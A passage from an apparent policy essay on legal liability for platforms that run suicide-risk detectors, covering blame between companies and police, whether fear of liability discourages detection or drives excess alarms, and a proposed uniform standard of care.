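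If police wrongly force their way into someone's home, the responsibility gap can appear again, because the company can say that the police decided how to enter, and the police can say they relied on the company. An operator should record the score, what the reviewer read and concluded, and exactly what staff told the police, so that it is possible to tell who was at fault.

### Whether fear of a duty discourages detection

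In the earlier example with the middle threshold, the detector and its reviewers identified 560 of 1,000 people at real risk and missed 440. Suppose courts held companies liable for missing people, but only if they had a detector. The company using this detector would face up to 440 claims, while a competitor without one would face none, even though it had helped nobody. Congress passed Section 230 to remove a similar penalty, after a court held Prodigy liable because it had tried to screen its users' posts.

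There is little sign that this fear has stopped the largest companies, since Meta and OpenAI both extended their detection in 2026. It may affect smaller companies more, and it could also influence how a company detects. For example, if the duty began only when a reviewer read a post, the company would have a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

Fear of liability can also produce too many alarms. In the earlier example, police visits did the people visited as much good as harm when 9.1 percent of the visits were justified. A company may instead compare its own legal costs. If it expects a missed suicide to cost it 100 times as much as a needless visit, it breaks even when 1 visit in 101, or about 1 percent, is justified. It would then choose the low threshold, even though nearly all of the extra visits would be needless.

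Lawmakers could reduce both problems by setting one standard of care for all large platforms, whether or not they already run a detector. The standard could cover how quickly reviewers must act on an urgent case and when they may call the police. A company that met the standard would not be liable for an individual miss or an honest mistake, but a company would be liable if it ignored a confirmed emergency or called the police without a proper review.
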